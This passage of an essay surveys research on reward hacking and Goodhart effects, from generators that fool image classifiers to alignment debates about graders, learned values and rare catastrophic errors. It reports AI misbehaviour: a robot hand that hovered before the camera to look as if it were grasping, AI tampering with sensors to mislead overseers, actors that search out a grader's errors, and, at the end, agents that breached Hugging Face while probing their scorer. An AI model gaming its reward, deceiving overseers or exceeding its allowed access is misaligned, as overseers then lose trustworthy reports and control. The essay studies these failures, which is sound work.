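Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms, because a plan that scores higher than another on this proxy is always worth at least as much to the owner.

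Allowing random choices removes this safety. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward. If it instead cleans only the attic, and only half the time, it earns 0.5 from each, so the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, if all stochastic policies are available, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. The result also holds when the policies are limited to those that are near-optimal or to those that are nearly deterministic. But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

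An image generator makes random choices, so the theorem applies to one that can represent every distribution over images. The proxy would then have to be a straight-line function of true quality. Suppose a clear 3 has a true value of 1 and a confidence of 1, a messy 3 has a true value of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.5, and static has 0 for both. The classifier ranks all three images correctly. But a generator that produces clear 3s 60% of the time and static 40% of the time averages 0.6 on both measures, while one that always produces messy 3s has a lower confidence, 0.5, and a higher true value, 0.9.

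The classifier in this example is not overconfident about static, and maximising its confidence would produce clear 3s. Hackability is therefore too common to be useful for predicting which classifiers a generator will exploit. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Their definition also counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to find and would do little harm. A real network can represent only some distributions, so the theorem may not apply to it exactly.

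They conclude that developers must prevent hacking by restricting the available policies or the amount of optimisation. A fixed pretrained generator, as in *Conditioning GAN Without Training Dataset*, restricts the policies, and a KL penalty limits the optimisation.

### Why optimisation first helps and then hurts

The true score often rises before it falls, as it did in the language model experiments, and the definition of hackability does not explain why. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation. It describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and every reward defines a direction in which its expected value rises fastest.

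In a simple example, a generator starts by producing a clear 3, a blank image and static, each a third of the time. The clear 3 has a true value of 1 and a classifier confidence of 0.9, the blank image has 0 for both, and the static has a true value of 0 and a confidence of 1. Training shifts the probabilities in the direction that raises the average confidence fastest.

| Stage | Clear 3 | Blank | Static | Average confidence | Average true value |
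|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Blank image eliminated | 47% | 0% | 53% | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| End of training | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At first, the generator raises the classifier's confidence mostly by producing fewer blank images, which also improves the true value. Once the probability of a blank image reaches zero, the path has hit a face of the solid and has to bend. From there, the generator can raise confidence only by replacing 3s with static.

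If the path starts inside the solid and the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees, the true reward is sure to rise at first. The angle is measured by subtracting each reward's average over the images and treating the results as vectors, and in this example it is about 65 degrees. The path may bend many times before it reaches the highest proxy reward, and the true reward can start to fall at each bend. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy reward rises less and less per unit of distance along the path.

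This second fact gives them a stopping rule. If the developer knows that the angle is at most $\theta$, training should stop at the first step $i$ where

$$\frac{J_R(\pi_{i+1}) - J_R(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1} - \eta_i\|} < \sin(\theta)\,\|R\|$$

Here $\eta_i$ lists how often policy $\pi_i$ takes each action in each state, and $\|R\|$ is the length of the proxy's arrow. In the example, $\|R\|$ is 0.78 and the right-hand side is 0.71. The gain per unit of distance is 0.78 until the blank image disappears and 0.07 afterwards, so the rule stops training at exactly the right moment. But if the developer wrongly believed the angle was at most 5 degrees, the right-hand side would be 0.068, which is less than 0.07, so training would continue until the generator produced only static.

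Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly drawn pairs of rewards. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That share depends on how the researchers drew the rewards, so it is not an estimate for learned classifiers. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops this early because it has to prevent a fall for every possible true reward within the permitted angle.

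For a classifier that is confident about static, the rule would keep the true reward from falling but leave a worthless generator. The angle gives every possible image equal weight, so with the $10^{100}$ genuine 3s and $10^{186}$ confident static images assumed earlier, its cosine is about $10^{-43}$, which is practically a right angle. The rule would therefore stop training at the first bend. If all the other images have a confidence of exactly 0, each image's probability at that bend is proportional to its confidence, as the 47% and 53% in the table are. This is the target of reward-proportional sampling, and here it consists almost entirely of static.

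### Small errors everywhere, large errors somewhere

A proxy is safe to maximise if it is nearly right on every input. Let $U(x)$ be the true value of an image and $R(x)$ the proxy, and suppose that they never differ by more than $e$. Let $x_R$ be the image with the highest proxy reward and $x_U$ the truly best image. Then

$$U(x_R) \;\ge\; R(x_R) - e \;\ge\; R(x_U) - e \;\ge\; U(x_U) - 2e$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because $x_R$ has the highest proxy reward. The loss from maximising the proxy is therefore at most $2e$, so an error of at most 0.01 gives a loss of at most 0.02. The same argument works for whole generators, because an average of errors can't exceed the largest one.

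For a classifier that assigns static a confidence of 0.9999, $e$ is nearly 1 and the bound is nearly 2. The bound is then uninformative, because the true value always lies between 0 and 1.

High test accuracy shows only that a classifier makes few errors, on average, on images like those in the test set. A classifier could label every possible handwritten digit correctly but give its highest confidence to a single image of static. Its error on a test set of digits would be zero, but a generator that maximised the classifier's confidence would produce only that static.

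A low average error limits the largest error if the test distribution gives every image a probability of at least some positive $q$. With an average error of $\delta$, no image can have an error above $\delta/q$, so maximising the proxy loses at most $2\delta/q$ of the true reward. For images of 784 black or white pixels, $q$ is at most about $10^{-236}$. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 0.02 would therefore require an average error below $10^{-238}$, which no test could measure.

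In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call the general problem an error-regret mismatch: the reward model has low error on the data, but the policy trained on it has high regret, meaning that it falls far short of the best achievable true reward. They identify the shift in distribution during training as the main source. They prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret, but that no fixed level of test error is low enough for every data distribution.

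John_Maxwell proposes a contest that would measure regret directly. A program receives labelled examples of an unknown function and must name the input it expects to have the highest value. Its score depends on how far that input's true value falls below the function's maximum, and it can abstain for a score of zero. The organisers can restrict the choice to a region with few or no labelled examples, where a model that extrapolates badly would be most likely to fail.

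### Telling the failures apart in practice

A developer who has only the generator's samples and their high scores can run three tests. One is to compute how probable each sample is under a separate generative model of the data that wasn't used in training. Static should be far less probable than real digits, while a photograph of an empty field should fall within the normal range for photographs.

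A sample can also be too probable. Suppose a simple model makes each of 784 pixels white independently with probability 0.1. A blank black image is then about $e^{171}$ times more probable than a particular image with 78 white pixels, even though nearly all the model's samples have roughly 78. The developer should therefore check whether the samples' probabilities fall within the range for real images, not just whether they exceed a lower limit. Learned densities can also be unreliable, as with Grathwohl and colleagues' joint model.

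Rescoring the samples with an independent classifier catches errors that are specific to the one used in training. John_Maxwell calculates that if one classifier is 99% accurate, another is 99.9% accurate, and their errors are uncorrelated, the weaker one is wrong in about 10 of every 11 disagreements. But neither accuracy figure applies to samples unlike the data, and the two classifiers may well share errors there, as the networks that Nguyen and colleagues tested did.

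A second classifier trained on the same photographs would probably also mistake grass for cows, so the developer would need one whose training data included cows in other settings. Even then, a low score from the second classifier does not prove that the samples are outside the data distribution. The two classifiers may disagree just as much about ordinary inputs, as in Langevin and colleagues' work on molecules, so the developer should first measure how much they disagree on real held-out examples. If they disagree no more on generated samples, regressional Goodhart is a sufficient explanation.

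A person can identify both static and empty fields at a glance. A few samples are enough unless the failure is rare. If 1% of the images are bad, a person who looks at 300 of them has a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad image. To catch the boat's failure, a person has to watch the race, because a single frame would look normal.

Inspection becomes unreliable when human approval is the reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained with human feedback to grasp an object. It learned instead to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. A second camera that had not influenced the feedback would have shown that the hand was not grasping the object. An agent that studies its scorer may find out about the second camera too, so the developer also has to examine what the agent did to obtain its score.

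## What the failure is taken to show about AI alignment

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Several of them have treated image generators as evidence about whether a machine could learn human values well enough to act on them. They disagree about what the evidence shows, because a system can learn to produce examples of a concept, as a face generator does, or to recognize them, as a digit classifier does. A classifier that has learned digits can still give its highest score to an image of static.

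### The argument from faces

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) responds to an older argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky that human value is fragile. Yudkowsky argued that leaving one component out of a description of human values could lead to a future people would find almost worthless. For example, an AI whose goals took no account of boredom might repeat the same perfect moment forever.

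Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face, yet image generators almost never leave out the nose. She shows eight generated faces, not selected for quality, and remembers only one bad failure, a face made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. A system trained on many examples tends to make smaller errors, and fragility to missing components is weak evidence about the effects of those smaller errors.

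Her argument needs three premises: that machine learning can learn human values from examples, that the remaining errors will be small, and that small errors in values do little damage. For the third, she points out that people's values differ, perhaps even after long reflection, so leaving the future to an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to other people. She also can't think of a value system that is close enough to human values to survive training but disastrous in practice. She makes one exception to the second premise, because training might produce a system that only pretends to share the intended goals, and its real goals could then be almost anything.

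Face generators support the first premise, since they show that training can capture something very complicated. The other two depend on what "small" means. If the learned values were nearly right in every situation, maximising them would lose little. In their reply to Grace, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein accept this but expect the learned values to be right in ordinary situations and badly wrong in a few others.

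The main example is an AI that tampers with sensors to make the people watching believe nothing is wrong. A reward learned from those people's judgements could give the tampering a high score. Differences between people don't help identify this kind of error, because nearly everyone would object to the tampering if they knew about it.

Classifiers make exactly this kind of error, as Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images showed. So when a system searches for high scores, a classifier's low average error on familiar inputs is weak support for Grace's third premise.

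### The most face-like image

The alignment researcher Nate Soares objected that Grace's test was too easy. Her pictures were ordinary samples from a generator, and no one had searched for the image that a machine would rate most face-like. He would be impressed only if that image looked human.

Jenner and Treutlein prefer the harder test because a face generator only has to reproduce an existing distribution, for which there are plenty of examples, while developers who want an AI to outperform people have no examples of the performance they want. The obvious alternative is to train a discriminator to recognise good results and then search for whatever it scores highest. They say that when the discriminator is trained to recognise faces, this search doesn't produce a face.

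Nobody in the dispute ran the search on a face discriminator, but the experiments on digits and photographs suggest that the prediction is probably right. It may not hold for every classifier, since Santurkar and colleagues produced recognisable photographs with a limited search against an adversarially trained one.

The claim that imitation can't exceed its examples also needs qualifying, because choosing the best of several samples can improve on the typical one, at least until the search goes too far. Developers who can measure the true result, as Yun and colleagues could, can go further.

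Ege Erdil, a forecaster who criticised Grace's argument in a recorded conversation with Ronny Fernandez, noted that the website she used had relied on a generative adversarial network. If her pictures came from one, the generator learned by raising the scores its images received from a discriminator that kept training on real faces. Erdil expects that a generator trained against a frozen discriminator would eventually find a defect in it and produce images that are obviously wrong to people.

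Grace's pictures are therefore evidence that optimising against a discriminator can work, as long as the discriminator keeps receiving real examples. This is easy to arrange for faces but much harder for plans that are better than anything people have devised, because no real examples of such plans exist.

### Sampling plans instead of maximising a score

A defender of Grace's analogy replied that Soares had attacked a method that developers of image generators don't use. However much computation a diffusion model uses, it does not look for the most face-like image. A planning system could work in the same way, by sampling from

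$$p(\text{plan} \mid \text{goal}) \propto p(\text{plan})\; p(\text{goal} \mid \text{plan})$$

The first factor is a model of realistic plans, and the second is a judge that estimates whether a plan achieves the goal. The model of plans could learn from simulated attempts as well as human behaviour, so the planner would not be limited to strategies people have thought of.

In this design, an unrealistic plan corresponds to a grotesque face, and it would simply fail. A dangerous plan corresponds to a realistic picture of the wrong thing, such as a corpse when the user asked for a happy person. Such a plan would appear if the judge could not tell good plans from bad ones. The defender proposes retraining the judge as the planner improves and testing the whole system in a simulation first.

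The evidence on priors supports the central claim, although priors offer less protection as the score's influence grows. The defender acknowledges this for diffusion planners, where increasing the judge's influence produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

A prior also does not protect against realistic plans that the judge overrates, just as it did not protect against images of empty fields that a classifier scores as cows. If harmful plans that fool the judge are 100 times as common under the prior as excellent plans, the planner produces about 100 of them for every excellent one.

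Accurate image classifiers existed years before realistic image generators. The defender is optimistic about the judge because this suggests that judging plans may be easier than making them. But those classifiers were accurate on ordinary photographs, and a search for high-scoring images could still fool them. Their accuracy is therefore little evidence of how well a judge would withstand a planner that searches for high-scoring plans.

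Retraining the classifier requires correct labels for its mistakes. Fernandez points out that people can tell almost perfectly whether a picture shows a face, but are much worse at telling whether an action serves human values. A person can label static as "not a 3" in a second or two. If the same person approved a harmful plan because it looked good, retraining on that label would teach the classifier to approve it too.

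### Good averages and rare disasters

Erdil's other objection applies even to a generator that never searches for high scores. He guesses that one or two in every million faces from the website would look very unrealistic. Such rare failures hardly matter for faces, because a bad picture does almost no harm and the developer can use it to improve the model, but they would matter a great deal if a single bad decision could cause a catastrophe.

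Suppose that each good decision gains 1 unit of value and that one decision in a million is bad. If a bad decision loses 10 units, the average is still almost exactly 1. If it loses 10 million, the average is about −9, even though 99.9999% of decisions are good. A measured error rate therefore can't show that a system is safe without some limit on how much value an error can lose.

Erdil credits Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, with the distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes learning. Developers can deploy a system, wait for mistakes and correct them when the stakes are low, but when the stakes are high, the first mistake may be impossible to recover from.

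Fernandez accepted the arithmetic but found the error rate reassuring. He had expected about 70% of superintelligent systems to aim for a worthless future, so he saw a system that goes wrong once in a million attempts as a great improvement. Erdil answered that many such systems would make many decisions. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of error, a million independent decisions have a 63% chance of including at least one error.

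Searching for high scores makes rare errors more common. If each plan has a one-in-a-million chance of being bad, and bad plans score highest, a system that generates a million plans and picks the highest-scoring one has a 63% chance of choosing a bad plan on its first decision. Soares's objection depends on the search favouring errors, so it is separate from Erdil's, which requires only that each error be very damaging.

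Fernandez also suggested training the judge to give low scores whenever people disagree or feel unsure. Erdil replied that an AI could still propose plans that people would confidently and wrongly approve. The penalty for disagreement in a classifier ensemble has the same limit, since it does not lower the score when all the members make the same error.

### Agents that aim for a high grade

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, draws a broader conclusion in *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022). He considers AI systems with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. Suppose a developer wants diamonds, builds a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, and succeeds in making the actor aim for the highest estimate. The actor then looks for

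$$\arg\max_{\text{plan}}\; \text{Grader}(\text{plan})$$

A plan that the grader hugely overestimates meets the agent's aim of a high rating better than one that produces many real diamonds. Turner concludes that the developer has built an agent that searches for the grader's mistakes, while the grader is meant to avoid them. He considers it unwise to build a system whose parts work against each other.

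Turner illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about doing what she would judge to be hard work, or about working hard itself. Both versions of the boy would study at first. As the first became cleverer, he would look for anything that made her judge his work more favourably, including arguments that misled her. The second would have no reason to do so. He walks away from friends who are discussing a video game because he expects the conversation to distract him in his maths class. He still compares plans, but he isn't trying to get a high rating.

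Turner's argument partly supports Grace. He imagines two people obsessed with diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, and expects both to go on making diamonds if they became superintelligent. He does not expect the same of an AI that aims for high evaluations of its diamond production. So he thinks an agent can have somewhat imperfect values without disaster, but that even a slightly imperfect grader is dangerous if an agent aims for a high score from it.

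He is about 95% confident that developers will not train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. He allows some exceptions. An actor with very few possible actions would have little room to exploit the grader. A grader that approves one specific plan and rejects all others would also be safe, but the developer would already have to know that plan.

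Turner thinks capping the score would not remove the problem either, because many bad plans could reach the maximum along with the good ones, just as static reaches a classifier's maximum confidence.

### Objections to Turner's argument

Rohin Shah, who also works on alignment, objected that the comparison was uneven. Turner assumes that the developer has given one agent the right values but has failed to build a reliable grader for the other. Giving an agent values also requires training, which can go wrong. If a developer mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewards the plan that produced them, the agent may learn to value pictures. The mother's son might likewise come to value difficult challenges, and so take ever harder courses and get worse and worse grades.

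Shah also thinks a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the actor can't find its errors. The grader could examine the actor's reasoning and training history as well as the finished plan, and reject any plan that would make the actor much smarter without improving the grader.

Turner answered that an agent that values diamonds wants to avoid being wrong about them, so it has a reason to avoid plans that might deceive it, while an agent that aims for a high grade has a reason to seek such plans out. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with their length, and a single badly overrated plan could ruin the result.

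Shah was not convinced that valuing diamonds directly avoids the difficulty. The agent might find a cheaper manufacturing process that leaves impurities in the stones. It would then have to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, and its search for efficiency would keep producing doubtful cases. Its concept of a diamond would have to stay accurate on the cases this search produces, much as a grader must.

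Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, initially argued that people choose plans by optimising the output of something like a grader, and that a general AI would have to do the same. Turner disagreed. In a later comment, Byrnes wrote that people do what seems like a good idea to them, almost by definition, but that only some, such as hedonists, make the good feeling itself their goal. Turner found nothing to disagree with in this, since he objects only to agents with that kind of goal.

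This answer narrows Turner's argument considerably, because a system can use a score to choose between plans without making the score its goal. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that such a system may still run into the grader's errors by accident if it compares enough plans. People search through fairly few ideas, and some still talk themselves into dangerous ideologies. An AI meant to do better than people might have to search more. Dai also warned that agents that search less thoroughly could lose to those that search for the best plan.

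Turner replied that he considers at most about three plans himself, and that an exhaustive search wastes effort on plans designed to deceive. The number of candidates makes a large difference, as it did in best-of-$n$ selection. If one plan in 1,000 is bad but gets the top score, choosing from three candidates picks a bad plan only 0.3% of the time. But as Shah pointed out, something has to generate those three plans. If training has taught the agent to propose bad plans, considering only a few doesn't protect against them.

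### From images to plans

Experiments with classifiers strongly support one of Turner's premises, that a search for high scores can find a grader's errors. Gupta and colleagues found such errors with random pixel changes, which shows that the search requires neither great intelligence nor knowledge of how the grader works.

The experiments also support his observation that simple goals are not much easier to grade securely than complicated ones. He expects a superintelligent actor to exploit a grader even for tasks as simple as planting flowers or playing noughts and crosses, so he doubts that the complexity of human values is the main obstacle. Recognising a handwritten 3 is also a simple task, yet digit classifiers were among the easiest to fool.

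But these results do not settle whether Turner's alternative is better. His criticism does not cover using a grader to give rewards during training, because training on a reward does not necessarily produce an agent that aims for the reward. Most of the image generators discussed so far were trained this way. After training, a generator can run without the classifier, and its weights do not have to represent the score.

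Such generators can still produce the errors that their training rewarded. The ones Hong and colleagues trained drew artefacts without consulting the reward for each new picture. This supports Shah's objection, because a mistake in the reward can shape what a system does after training even if the system does not search for high scores. Searches that optimise one image at a time are closer to Turner's actor, and they exploit the same kinds of error, so an overconfident classifier is a problem for both designs.

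Image experiments also have no clear counterpart to the boy who values hard work. A generator trained only on real digits draws good 3s without aiming for a score, but it learned from thousands of finished examples. Turner and Shah disagree about whether training can instil a value that persists in situations without examples, and experiments with digit images can't settle this.

The largest gap in the analogy concerns harm. Static that a classifier scores as a 3 is useless, but it doesn't do anything. A plan that exploits a grader might be equally inert, such as a string of meaningless commands. A dangerous plan has to both mislead the grader and have large effects in the world, as tampering with sensors would. Experiments on images show that misleading inputs are common and easy to find, but they don't estimate how many misleading plans would also have large effects. The defender's claim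 that unrealistic plans would fail is also untested.

The best evidence on this point is that OpenAI agents breached a real company, Hugging Face. METR interprets the attack as mainly an attempt by the agents to understand their scorer. One incident can't show how often a search for a high score would lead to harm, but it does show that such harm is possible with current systems, which no experiment on fooling images could have established.
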